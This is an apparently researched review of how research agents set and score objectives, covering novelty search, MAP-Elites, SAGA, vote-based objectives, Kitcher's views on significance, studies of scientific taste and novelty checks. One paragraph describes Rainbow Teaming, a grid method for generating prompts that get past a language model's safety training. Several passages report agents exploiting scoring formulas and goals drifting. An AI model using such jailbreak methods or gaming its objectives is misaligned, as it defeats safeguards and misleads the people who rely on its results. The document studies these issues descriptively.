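Then Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls. Novelty search now succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could score highly by wandering off in a new direction. Rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in 2 of 100. An agent exploring a health dataset can likewise test day of birth against hearing in the left ear, then the right ear, then eyesight, and never run out of new results. In a later experiment with 360 random mazes, novelty search solved more than the alternatives, but no method reliably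 solved many of the mazes with the longest routes. Lehman and Stanley accept that novelty search also struggles to reach specific ambitious goals.

Critics object that novelty is itself an objective. Lehman and Stanley reply that an ordinary objective describes where the search should go, while novelty depends only on where it has already been. That difference is real, but someone still has to define novelty, and it still determines which candidates survive. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. The robot's final position was an obvious basis for measuring novelty in a maze, but nobody has an equally obvious way to measure the distance between two scientific findings.

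### Archives of varied solutions

Novelty search doesn't reward performance, so later algorithms, such as novelty search with local competition, reward both novelty and performance. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced another, MAP-Elites. The user picks a few features and divides their possible values into a grid, and each cell keeps the best solution found so far with feature values in that cell's range.

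*Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) describes how the grid fills up. The algorithm starts with random solutions, then repeatedly picks a stored solution at random, changes it and finds the cell where the new version belongs. It keeps the new version if the cell is empty or if the new version performs better than the solution already there.

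A health institute could arrange findings by outcome and by the group of people studied. A finding about sleep in older women would then compete only with other findings about sleep in older women, so one spectacular result on diabetes could not crowd out everything else. The institute would still have to choose which features to sort by. If it included day of birth, the archive would fill with meaningless findings, because it would keep the best-supported one for every combination of features.

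Raileanu's team used such a grid in Rainbow Teaming, a system that generates varied prompts for getting past a language model's safety training. The grid crossed categories of risk with styles of attack, and a prompt that worked in one cell became the starting point for prompts in another. Raileanu suggests doing the same with research ideas and methods, and scoring them for novelty, diversity and interestingness as well as performance. An idea with no present use could then stay in the grid until another idea made it useful. She says these qualities are hard to measure, and her stopgap is to ask a language model what a person would find interesting.

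### Asking a model what people would find interesting

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues had already tried this in *OMNI* (2023) with agents that learn to play games. They argue that programs end up exploiting any hand-written formula for interestingness, while a language model has learned from people's writing what they find interesting.

One test of OMNI used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. The test mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting exactly six pieces of wood, and 1,023 that were too hard to learn. OMNI first favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. It then prompts GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with a list of tasks the agent already does well, to predict which of the others people would find interesting. If GPT-3 labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies that task's chance of selection by 0.001.

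| How the system chose tasks | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 14 |

The filter helped even on the full task list, which included the boring tasks, and did almost as well as one that used the researchers' labels. However, the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and GPT-3 mainly had to recognize that collecting six pieces of wood is much like collecting five. There are no comparable labels for scientific ideas.

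*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) describes a later system that writes new tasks in code. Its model cannot read the whole archive at once, so it judges whether each new task is interestingly different from the most similar earlier ones. This should catch near-duplicates, but an agent can exploit the model's preferences as easily as an automated reviewer's.

### SAGA: an agent that rewrites its objective

OMNI changes the tasks but keeps the same test of whether a task is interesting. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGA, which changes the scoring itself. A scientist gives SAGA a broad goal in plain language, such as designing an antibiotic that is potent, safe and possible to make. SAGA then works in two loops.

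In the outer loop, a planner proposes measurable objectives and an implementer writes a program to score each one. If the implementer cannot compute an objective reliably, the planner proposes another. The inner loop then generates candidates, keeps the highest-scoring ones and uses them to generate more. An analyser then examines the scores and individual candidates and reports what is wrong with them. The planner uses that report to add objectives or change their weights for the next round of the outer loop.

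SAGA has three levels of human involvement. In co-pilot mode, scientists review both the analysis and the new objectives. In semi-pilot mode, they comment only on the analysis. In autopilot mode, SAGA does everything itself.

One task was to design a new antibiotic against *E. coli*. When Du and colleagues ran the inner loop alone with fixed objectives, it produced molecules with high predicted activity that made poor drugs. In autopilot mode, the analyser found that many top-scoring molecules contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. The planner then added a score for metabolic stability and a filter for drug-likeness. After that, more candidates passed evaluation measures that the researchers had hidden from SAGA.

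Du and colleagues made SAGA's top 28 molecules and tested them in the laboratory. Four stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth, at a fairly high concentration and alongside a substance that makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to penetrate. One of the four also had minimal toxicity to two types of human cell at its effective dose, and it looked unlike any known antibiotic. The researchers call it an initial hit whose potency and ability to enter bacteria still need work.

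Finding one promising molecule among 28 is a real result. But the paper reports no laboratory tests of molecules from the fixed-objective version, so the evidence that changing the objective helped comes from computer predictions. The added objectives were fairly standard. A medicinal chemist would check for stability and drug-likeness anyway, so SAGA mostly added requirements missing from its first list.

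### Objectives that vote

Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, worry that any single objective written by a language model will have blind spots, even if the system keeps replacing it. In their system, one agent writes new scoring functions and the others design solutions. The system keeps the old scoring functions and combines the votes of all of them.

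They tested it on planted 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle in which a solver must set many true-or-false variables to satisfy every condition in a long list, with three variables in each condition. A solver that is fast on small puzzles may be useless on large ones, and large puzzles take a lot of compute to run, so the choice of proxy matters a great deal.

Each scoring function ranks all the designs. Its vote has the weight:

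wᵢ = max(τᵢ, 0) · 0.9^a

Here τᵢ is the function's median rank correlation with the other functions, and a is its age in rounds. The system then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A function with a correlation of 0.6 that is five rounds old gets a weight of 0.35 before rescaling, slightly less than a new one with a correlation of 0.4. A function whose rankings mostly disagree with the others gets a weight of zero. A supervising "meta-agent" can also raise or lower individual weights.

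The search produced 42 scoring functions and 414 designs. On puzzles with 2,560 variables, the top-ranked design needed a median of about 655,000 steps. The existing solver, tuned separately, had solved fewer than half of them within 25 million steps. The researchers then compared several ways of setting the objective, starting each time from a solver that could handle 453 variables.

| Objective | Largest puzzle size mostly solved, after 166 new designs |
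|---|---|
| Voting, with the meta-agent | 1,280 |
| Voting, without the meta-agent | 905 |
| One fixed expert objective, run 1 | 2,560 |
| One fixed expert objective, run 2 | 640 |

The fixed expert objective produced both the best and the worst of these results, and its better run also found the fastest solver in the study. There were too few runs to tell which approach is better on average, but the study doesn't support the idea that changing objectives always beats a good fixed one. By contrast, three runs with fixed objectives that the team had chosen for their flaws never got past 453 variables.

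Voting did protect against one kind of mistake. The expert objective ranked one design second because its speed on small puzzles followed a neat curve, although nobody had tested it on more than 320 variables. The vote ranked it 172nd. But if most of the scoring functions share a mistake, their scores agree and they gain weight. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra call this an echo chamber. The risk is greater because the same language model wrote all the functions and also runs the meta-agent that is supposed to catch such errors.

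### Pareto dominance

A laboratory can keep its scores separate, rather than adding them together or combining them by vote, and discard only the results that another result dominates. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The results that no other result dominates form the Pareto front.

Suppose an agent reports three findings from the health dataset, each scored out of 10 on two measures.

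| Finding | Strength of evidence | Novelty | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sleep comes before weight gain | 9 | 3 | None |
| People on a blood-pressure medicine develop less dementia | 5 | 8 | None |
| Night-shift workers lose their hearing earlier | 4 | 6 | The medicine finding |

The institute can drop the hearing finding without deciding how much evidence a given amount of novelty is worth, but it must decide that to choose between the other two. If it adds a third measure, such as how easily someone could check a finding, and the hearing finding scores highest on it, that finding returns to the front. Apart from ties, adding a measure never removes a finding from the front, so a long list of criteria may leave almost everything on it.

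Obayashi, Kawagoe and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Manifold Optimization for Scientific Discovery*, faced this problem when they looked for gaps in aerodynamics research. They arranged 99 papers on a map by the similarity of their text and laid a grid of 441 points over it, with each point representing a possible research topic. They first ranked the points with a weighted sum, but they could find no scientific basis for the weights, so they used Pareto dominance instead.

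With six measures, 139 of the 441 points were undominated, which hardly narrowed the choice. About 164 would have remained if the six scores had been random and unrelated. The researchers then stopped using two of the measures to select points, because these described how far to trust a result, not why it might be interesting. The remaining four measured whether a point lay between research areas, how far it was from existing papers, how quickly the subject matter changed around it and how many papers supported it. With these four, 19 points were undominated, and removing three that scored zero for novelty left 16.

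Most of the narrowing therefore came from people deciding which measures should count, and the last step was a gate. Each added criterion makes dominance less selective and leaves more of the choice to whoever reads the list, even when it is added to avoid leaving something out. Obayashi and colleagues say that picking one of the 16 would need a preference from outside their analysis. They have not yet tested whether any of the 16 would make a good research project.

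### Who decides that a new goal is better

The main objection to changing goals is that something must still judge whether the new goal is better than the old one. Suppose the institute asks what predicts dementia, and the agent decides to study what predicts missing records instead. It may have found a serious flaw in the data, or it may have drifted to an easier question. A higher-level objective could be used to choose between the two goals, but Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra point out that this objective would also have to be specified and could also be gamed. They saw goals drift in early experiments that gave the agents more freedom.

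Novelty search can keep a strange result before anyone knows what it is for, but a person or a test must eventually identify it as useful. In the maze, a simple test for reaching the exit did this, and on Picbreeder, users did it by looking at the pictures.

One reply is to have people review each change of goal. This takes far less time than reviewing every candidate, because a single new objective may affect thousands of them. In SAGA's antibiotic task, chemists could point out unusual rings that would make a molecule hard to produce, and the system could avoid them from then on. But reviewers still have no explicit standard for judging a new goal. They have to rely on the same unwritten sense of what matters that the objective was meant to replace, and they may reject an odd-looking step that would have proved useful, which is the mistake Lehman and Stanley warn about. The evidence that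 review improves results is also mixed. In DNA sequence design, human feedback improved several biological measures, but autopilot did about as well overall.

The other reply is to fix the top-level aim, as SAGA does with the scientist's original instruction, and let only the objectives beneath it change. This is a good answer when an experiment can test the aim, because the experiment can also test the new objective. In another task, SAGA designed nanobodies, which are small antibodies, to attach to a protein that tumours use to evade the immune system. Three of the 24 that the researchers tested attached. The combined score that SAGA had developed separated these three from the rest (p = 0.03), which none of the standard measures did on its own. The experiment therefore tested the objective as well as the molecules, although three successes are very few.

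That kind of test works because everyone agrees on what it means for a nanobody to attach to its target. The problem was already set, and only the proxy changed. Du and colleagues acknowledge that SAGA needs objectives it can compute, and that for other problems it would need feedback from experts or a laboratory. An institute that aims to find something worth knowing can't run an experiment to settle whether dementia or missing records is the better topic. It could still fix the rules of evidence, let the agent propose new questions, and ask a scientist to approve each one after seeing the findings that prompted it.

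## Whether scientists agree on what is interesting or important

If an institute asks a scientist to approve each question its agent proposes, the outcome depends on which scientist it asks. An epidemiologist might welcome a study of missing records that a dementia specialist would reject. Developers who train an agent on a single score for how interesting a question is assume that such differences are small. If scientists mostly agree on what is interesting, a model can learn this from their past choices, but if taste varies between people or fields, the developers impose one group's taste on everyone who uses the agent.

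Averaging the ratings does not avoid this. Suppose half of the institute's scientists give one finding 9 out of 10 and the other half give it 1, while everyone gives a second finding 6. The averages are 5 and 6, so an agent trained on them would pursue the second kind of finding and neglect what half of the scientists value most.

Tong and colleagues, who trained a model to pick the more-cited of two papers, make a strong case that taste is shared. They appeal to Hume and to Immanuel Kant's *sensus communis*, a shared sense that leads a person to consider how others might judge. They also report that their model works in fields it was not trained on, which would be surprising if every field had its own taste.

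A model can predict citations well even if individual researchers hardly agree. Suppose 60% of the researchers in a field prefer paper A to paper B, and 1,000 of them each cite the one they prefer. Paper A will almost certainly get more citations, so a good model could pick the winner nearly every time. Yet two researchers chosen at random would prefer the same paper only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

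### Kitcher on significance

Even if all scientists agreed on what is important, they might be wrong, or might have no right to decide it alone. The philosopher Philip Kitcher makes this argument in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). In the chapter "Unacceptable Images" and later ones, he accepts that science discovers truths about a world independent of us. But many truths, such as the number of grains of sand on a particular beach, don't interest scientists. They look for significant truths, and Kitcher argues that significance depends on human interests, which change over time.

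Kitcher extends this to research that looks purely theoretical. A chemist may study a molecule only because its structure is a fascinating puzzle, but chemists may have first taken an interest in it because an earlier generation wanted to protect workers from hazardous conditions. The practical purpose is forgotten, and the question now seems interesting in itself. According to *Science and the Common Good* (2002), Kitcher's main departure from his earlier views was to reject any single standard of scientific significance.

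In *Organizing Inquiry*, Kitcher considers a community that tries to measure the value of knowledge and organises its research to maximise that measure. Developers do something close to this when they write an objective for a research agent. Kitcher argues that any such measure "will embody current ideas about epistemic significance", meaning ideas about which truths are worth knowing. Those ideas change as people learn more, so the value a community assigns to a discovery in advance may differ radically from the value it assigns afterwards. A model trained to predict citations from the 2010s has this problem even if its predictions are accurate, because those citations reflect what researchers valued at the time.

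Kitcher does not conclude that the public should simply vote on research projects. He calls that "vulgar democracy" and expects it to favour short-term benefits and a few fashionable topics. Instead he describes an ideal procedure:

1. People who represent the range of views in a society learn what each line of research might contribute, and revise their preferences accordingly. Kitcher calls the results tutored preferences.
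2. They explain these preferences to one another and draw up a joint list of the outcomes they want, with a weight for each. If they cannot agree, they vote.
3. Disinterested experts estimate how likely each project is to produce those outcomes.
4. An arbitrator works out which set of projects has the highest expected value at each possible budget, within agreed moral limits.
5. The representatives choose a budget and a research agenda.

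Suppose a sleep project has a 30% chance of producing an outcome that the representatives value at 10, and a dementia project has a 5% chance of producing one they value at 80. The expected values are 3 and 4, so the dementia project ranks first. If the group had included fewer carers and had valued the dementia outcome at 40, its expected value would be 2 and the sleep project would rank first, even though the experts' probabilities were the same. An AI system might learn to estimate those probabilities, but more accurate estimates would not help it decide whether to value the dementia outcome at 40 or 80.

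Kitcher uses this discussion as a standard for judging research institutions, whose decisions should come reasonably close to those it would produce. He does not expect any society to hold the discussion. He also sees a danger of conservatism, because research that conforms to people's present values might never reveal that those values rest on prejudice.

Brown (2010), in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, criticises Kitcher's account of significance and draws instead on the American pragmatists Charles Peirce and John Dewey, who developed theories of inquiry as problem-solving. Their approach would give an agent a more concrete starting point, since it could ask what problem a result helps to solve. But people have different problems, and the agent would still need to know whose to work on first. Kitcher (2013), in *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, himself set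 out to revive Dewey's programme and argued for developing the ideal of well-ordered science further.

### Truths that matter for what they explain

Many scientists think some truths are important regardless of what the public wants. Kitcher's example is the superconducting supercollider, a particle accelerator that American physicists failed to win public funding for. Its defenders thought discovering the Higgs boson would be worthwhile for its own sake, as a step towards explaining the structure of matter.

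The physicist Richard Feynman's test for important problems fits this view. According to a review of Kitcher's book in American Scientist, Feynman thought that solving an important problem also sheds unexpected light on other problems. The reviewer calls the ability to choose such problems scientific good taste and adds that "Democracy has nothing to do with it."

Feynman's test is attractive as an objective because a program could partly compute it, for example by counting how many other questions a result helps to answer. But the count depends on which questions are included. A faster way to count grains of sand would score highly if the list included how many grains there are on each beach. To exclude such questions, someone still has to decide which questions matter.

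Still, explanatory reach reduces the room for disagreement. A theory of how proteins fold would help answer so many different questions that it would rank above a link between day of birth and hearing on almost any reasonable list. It is harder to choose between two deep results in different fields. Kitcher accepts that particle physicists may be motivated by curiosity alone and may be justified in their work. But money, equipment and talent are limited, so a society that funds them is also deciding not to satisfy some other curiosity.

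### De Regt and the programme of computable aims

Alternatively, an agent could aim for understanding, which might be easier to define than importance. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, build on a definition by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. It says that scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, meaning that they can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, a sleep researcher who understands weight gain could say roughly what would happen to workers' weight if a factory ended its night shifts, without running a statistical model.

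The physicist Mario Krenn writes programs that design quantum experiments, and he had found that working out why a design succeeded could take weeks. De Regt's work led Krenn and his colleagues to write Theseus, an algorithm that represents experiments as simplified graphs. They immediately saw from one of its solutions how to extend a method of producing entangled particles to more complex quantum states.

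They have had less success understanding designs for gravitational wave detectors. Another of their programs found more than a dozen that should, in theory, be more sensitive than those physicists had developed over decades. After half a year of analysis, the researchers could calculate how the designs would perform but could not see why they worked. An objective that rewarded only sensitivity would score these designs highly, but one based on de Regt's definition would not.

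Krenn and Champion want to turn understanding, curiosity, surprise, interest, creativity and novelty into objectives that a program can compute. They also want the definitions to be "nonanthropocentric", meaning that they apply equally to human and artificial scientists. De Regt's definition of understanding meets that condition in principle, but a program cannot easily check whether an AI system has recognised a consequence "without exact calculation", because everything the system does is calculation. Krenn and Champion therefore suggest testing whether the system can teach its insight to someone else, though they admit that such tests cannot be run on a large scale.

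The definitions they discuss still tie an agent's aims to someone's interests. A definition that did not would be a major advance. Following psychologists, they describe interest as a combination of novelty, complexity and comprehensibility. Whether a result is new or comprehensible depends on what the person or machine judging it already knows and can understand, so the same definition will give different answers for people and machines. A machine with a far larger memory than ours might fully understand the detector designs. Its developers must still decide whether it should look for results that interest machines, physicists or the public.

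Chef Watson, an IBM program that invented recipes by maximising two scores, shows how human preferences can enter a program's objective. Its novelty score measured how much a new dish changed the distribution of known recipes, and its usefulness score predicted how pleasant the dish would taste. Chefs rated many of the results as both novel and pleasant. But IBM had based the usefulness score on data from human tasters, so tasters from another country might have led the program to different dishes.

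Krenn and Champion expect people to keep making this choice by setting the broad directions of research and allocating resources, guided by social goals and ethics as well as by science. Their definitions could help an agent pursue a direction that people have chosen. They also worry that hidden biases in an agent's design could lead it to leave parts of science unexplored. A score presented as neutral would make such biases harder to notice.

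### Theorems that mathematicians single out

The most detailed evidence on how much taste differs in practice comes from mathematics. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) examined about 237,000 theorems in Mathlib and three ways people had singled some of them out. Contributors had listed 3,205 as the main results of their files. Curators had put some on lists, such as a list of 100 famous theorems. And 1,684 had names in the documentation, such as Fermat's little theorem.

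Gangloff described each theorem by a set of measurable features, including the length of its statement, the length of its proof and how many subfields the proof drew on. He then fitted a model in which the value of theorem x to group c is a weighted sum:

I_c(x) = Σ w_c,k · φ_k(x), with w_c = w₀ + δ_c

Here φ_k(x) is the k-th feature, w₀ is a set of weights that all groups share, and δ_c is the group's own deviation from them. To measure how much is shared, Gangloff ranked each group's theorems twice, with its own weights and with the shared weights alone. He scored each ranking by its AUC (here, how often a singled-out theorem ranks above another), which is 0.5 for a random ranking. The share of the signal that the shared weights keep is therefore:

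s_c = [AUC(w₀) − 0.5] / [AUC(w_c) − 0.5]

| How people singled out theorems | AUC, own weights | AUC, shared weights | Signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results of a file | 0.783 | 0.758 | 91% |
| Curated lists | 0.833 | 0.829 | 99% |
| Named theorems | 0.830 | 0.822 | 98% |

The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, rest on a deep chain of earlier results and draw on several subfields. Surprisingly, tastes did not differ between subfields such as algebra and probability. Weights fitted to a single subfield predicted the choices made in that subfield no better than weights fitted to all of them, and the same was true of about 30 categories of ordinary mathematics papers.

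The figure of 91 to 99% means that one shared set of weights predicts each group's choices almost as well as the group's own weights do, though neither predicts them perfectly. It is not the proportion of theorems on which mathematicians agree, and the three groups mostly singled out different theorems. The shared weights also came partly from the choices they were predicting. Gangloff ran a harder test, training the weights on one group and using them to predict another group's choices. By the same formula, these weights kept between 73% and 95% of the signal. That still suggests a good deal of common taste, but less than the 91 to 99% figure does.

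Individual mathematicians differed too. Gangloff looked at which results 500 prolific authors chose to state in the introductions of their papers. He split each author's papers in half and estimated from each half how the author deviated from the shared weights. The two estimates correlated at only 0.15 to 0.27, but this was four to six times the correlation between random sets of papers from the same category. Personal taste was therefore real and fairly stable, though accounting for it improved predictions very little.

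Gangloff also compared the features with a language model that rated how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem. When the language model was given the proofs, the two did about equally well on main results and named theorems. The language model did better on curated lists (0.820 against 0.775), which Gangloff attributes to its knowledge of the landmark results that mathematicians teach and survey. Combining the two worked better than either alone. The language model was an open one from 2024, so a current one might do better.

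The most encouraging result for a research agent is that the predictions did not depend on hindsight. Adding information about how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve them. Gangloff also trained a model on the curated lists as they stood at earlier dates. It ranked the theorems that curators added over the next two and a half years at a median of the 87th to 89th percentile.

The method worked much less well on choices an agent would often face. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features picked out the real theorem in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for random guessing. They also predicted poorly which definitions mathematicians considered important, because a definition's importance depended more on its later use. An agent that invents a new concept may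 therefore have to keep it for a while before anyone can tell how important it is.

The study also does not show that other sciences work the same way. Mathematicians can record a result, its proof and everything it depends on in a formal library, while a biologist's result also depends on equipment, samples and the behaviour of living things. Even in ordinary mathematics papers, predictions from a statement's features alone had an AUC of only 0.529. Tong and colleagues' best model was also more accurate on mathematics papers (89.7%) than on papers outside mathematics, physics and computer science (77.4%), so mathematics may be unusually predictable.

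Gangloff also assumes that value is a linear sum, so his model cannot represent a mathematician who values novelty only in theorems with short statements. Tastes that depend on features he did not measure, such as elegance, would look like noise in his data. He points out that his groups were trained in the same mathematical culture, so their agreement is evidence only of "intersubjectivity", since they may have learned to value the same things.

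He tested this by applying Mathlib's weights to two other formal libraries, Metamath and HOL Light. These weights predicted Metamath's own list of 100 theorems almost as well as weights fitted to that library, and they predicted theorems named after people slightly better. But they failed on Metamath's other named results, many of which were elementary laws such as the commutative law. They ranked those below ordinary theorems.

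### SciMuse and the interests of group leaders

The largest test outside mathematics gives less reason for confidence. *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) describes SciMuse, a system that uses GPT-4 to propose a joint project for two researchers based on their recent papers. Gu and Krenn asked 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, to rate suggestions from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting).

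The group leaders gave 4,451 ideas an average rating of 2.40. The most common rating was 1, but about a quarter of the ideas received a 4 or 5. In a small blind comparison, six group leaders gave similar ratings to AI ideas and to ideas by doctoral students, who had ten minutes for each, so poor AI writing alone does not explain the low average.

Gu and Krenn then tested whether a program could predict which ideas would receive a 4 or 5. GPT-4o compared pairs of ideas, using the titles of each scientist's recent papers, and reached an AUC of 0.67. A small neural network given only data on the concepts reached 0.63. Of the network's top five suggestions, 49% were highly rated, about twice the overall rate. This accuracy is useful for choosing ideas to show a scientist, but too low to let an agent discard the rest.

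In these ratings, citations were also a poor proxy for interest. Gu and Krenn generated some ideas from pairs of concepts that another model predicted would attract many citations. These ideas scored 2.35 on average, compared with 2.45 for ideas from random pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. But concepts with more past citations had higher predicted impact, and the ideas generated from them were rated less interesting. An agent rewarded for expected citations might therefore favour popular topics that experienced scientists find less interesting.

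Gangloff's high figures and SciMuse's low ones don't settle whether scientists share the same taste, because the studies measured different things. Gangloff predicted which finished results groups of mathematicians had singled out, while Gu and Krenn predicted one person's reaction to a rough idea. A group's choices can be much easier to predict than its members' opinions, as in the example of the two papers.

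SciMuse also could not measure agreement, because only one person rated each idea. Gu and Krenn did this partly because showing an early idea to several groups could cause disputes over credit. The group leaders preferred ideas closer to their own research, perhaps because what scientists find interesting depends on what they work on, or perhaps because they understood those ideas better. The study cannot distinguish these explanations. Differences in how strictly people rated may also explain some of the prediction errors.

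Krenn and Champion acknowledge that, even with more than 4,000 ratings, they cannot yet explain what makes an idea interesting.

### What would settle the matter

A better study would have many scientists rate the same findings, then rate some of them again a few months later. The second rating is necessary to distinguish differences in taste from inconsistency in each scientist's own judgments. The NeurIPS committees that disagreed about half of the accepted papers may have had different tastes, or the same reviewers might have changed their minds a week later. The people who rated how interesting AutoDiscovery's hypotheses were gave only one set of ratings each, so their ratings can't distinguish the two either.

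Suppose one scientist's ratings on two occasions correlate at 0.6, while the ratings of two different scientists correlate at 0.3. About half of what is stable in a scientist's judgement is shared with colleagues, and the rest is personal taste. If the correlation between scientists were 0.55, nearly all of it would be shared, and a single score would represent most scientists well. Researchers could make the same comparison within and between fields to see whether scientists agree more with others in their own field. They could ask scientists to rate published findings, which would avoid the disputes over credit that worried Gu and Krenn.

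Agreement among scientists today might only reflect a shared fashion, so the scores should also predict later judgements in experimental fields. Researchers could score several hundred new results in biology or materials science. They would keep the scores secret, because agents and funders who used them could direct attention to the highly ranked results and so make the predictions come true. Five years later, the researchers could check which results other laboratories had built on, which had entered textbooks and which had changed medical practice. They would then use Gangloff's method to compare one set of weights for all fields with separate weights for each.

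Such forecasts would show whether scientists' judgements are shared and lasting, but Kitcher's question concerns everyone research affects. An institute could study part of that question by asking patients and carers to rank possible projects after they had learned what each might achieve. If their rankings were similar to the scientists', a score learned from scientists would serve both groups. Otherwise, the institute would have to decide how much weight to give each group before writing its agent's objective.

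## Whether novelty scores lead agents to new ideas

Scientists who disagree about which results matter usually agree that an agent doesn't need to rediscover known ones. Many developers therefore use a novelty score, which compares an idea with the published literature, to stop research agents from repeating old work and to steer them towards new ideas. Some scores detect repeats well, at least when the earlier paper is included in the comparison. There is much less evidence that any of them leads agents to new ideas.

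### Measuring distance from the literature

Most agents judge an idea's novelty by comparing it with existing papers. A language model turns the idea into search queries, reads the results and decides whether any paper is too similar, as in The AI Scientist's literature filter. The number of papers retrieved varies. A check that Stanford researchers built in 2024 searches until it has 100 papers or has run ten rounds, then compares the idea with the ten closest papers one at a time. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a newer system that retrieves two papers through Google.

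Other measures need no judgement from a model. One uses a concept graph, which has a node for each scientific term and a link between terms that papers have discussed together. Krenn and Champion explain that an idea can count as novel if it joins two terms that are not yet linked.

Another measure of novelty uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The simplest score is the average distance between an idea's embedding and those of the nearest papers. It fails when fields are mixed, because papers lie closer together in some fields than in others. Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, tested a version that uses the five nearest abstracts. Its AUC for telling novel papers from non-novel ones was 0.856 in machine learning and 0.699 in medicine, but 0.362 on the two combined, which is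 worse than guessing.

Their own measure, Relative Neighbor Density (RND), corrects for this by comparing an idea with its neighbours:

ND(x) = (1/Q) · Σ d(x, vₖ)

score = 100 · (number of the P nearest papers whose ND ≤ the idea's ND) / P

Here d is the distance between two embeddings, and the sum runs over the Q papers nearest to x. Wang and colleagues set Q to 50 and P to 100. A score of 80 means the idea is at least as far from its neighbors as 80 of its 100 nearest papers are from theirs.

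RND had an AUC of 0.795 on the combined fields, compared with 0.597 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 when given ten related papers. But the "novel" papers in this test were all from 2024 or 2025, and the "non-novel" ones were mostly older papers with very high citation counts. Wang and colleagues give *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind modern language models, as an example of a non-novel idea because so much later work resembles it. The test therefore shows that RND can distinguish recent papers from famous old ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases would be harder.

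### A reworded old idea and a small but important change

Suppose an agent working on the health dataset makes two proposals. The first rewords a 1994 paper that nobody followed up, which found that people on a certain medicine lose their hearing earlier. The second reverses the common claim that short sleep leads to weight gain, proposing that people gain weight first and then sleep badly. If nobody had tested that order, the result could change the advice doctors give.

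The table applies RND to both, with invented distances and with P and Q reduced to 5.

| | Reworded old idea | Reversed claim |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to the five nearest papers | 0.05, 0.40, 0.42, 0.44, 0.44 | 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 |
| Average distance (ND) | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| ND of those five papers | 0.22, 0.25, 0.29, 0.31, 0.43 | 0.09, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15, 0.16 |
| Novelty score | 80 | 20 |

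The 1994 paper is a near match in the embedding, at a distance of 0.05, but averaging hides this. The match would matter even less if the average covered 50 papers (Q = 50). If the other 49 were 0.40 away on average, even an exact copy would lower the average only to 0.392. The reversed claim gets a low novelty score because it uses the same words as hundreds of other papers.

A novelty score based on a concept graph would be wrong in the same two cases, for different reasons. The graph would already link sleep and weight, regardless of which comes first. If the agent coined new terms for the medicine's effect on hearing, the graph would contain no link between those terms.

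### How often the checks are wrong

*An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) tested ten measures by changing the literature each one compared papers against. Adding an exact copy of a paper to that literature lowered the paper's score on one measure, RND, 99% of the time, and adding a paraphrase lowered it 97% of the time. The test counted any drop, even one too small to notice. Scattering a quarter of the paper's claims among other papers lowered its RND score only 53% of the time.

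Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, measured both kinds of error in novelty checks from working research agents. They had a model disguise 95 recent papers as 380 new proposals, and included each original among the roughly 20 papers given to the check. They also collected 400 model-written ideas that were absent from the earlier literature but that researchers later published, at least in part. Most of the checks used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

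| Check | Disguised papers caught (of 380) | Rejected with the original removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford check from 2024 | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| The AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| The AI Scientist, second version | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw (word matching) | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

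An agent that relied on the Stanford check would reject nearly every idea that people later found worth publishing. But in its original setting, with an older model and its own searches, the check rejected only about 1% of proposals. Its strictness depends on which model judges the ideas and which papers the search finds, so a pass is hard to interpret without knowing both.

Liu and colleagues built ClaimNov, which divides a proposal into a few claims and looks for earlier claims of the same type, such as a problem or a result. It rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, and a stronger model then makes the final judgment. This suits ordinary research, which mostly adds something to known work. When Liu and colleagues inserted one known contribution into each of 100 new proposals, ClaimNov kept 91 and CoI-Agent kept 76. Such a check might also detect that the sleep claim had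 been reversed. But in this test ClaimNov did not have to find the original among millions of papers, and the same model wrote the disguises and judged them.

### Reuse without credit

Models have more trouble recognising a plagiarised proposal when they must find the original themselves. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, had GPT-4o write deliberately plagiarised proposals from 480 papers. GPT-4o recognised the plagiarism 89.0% of the time when given the source, but only 68.5% when it had to search for it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 51.3%.

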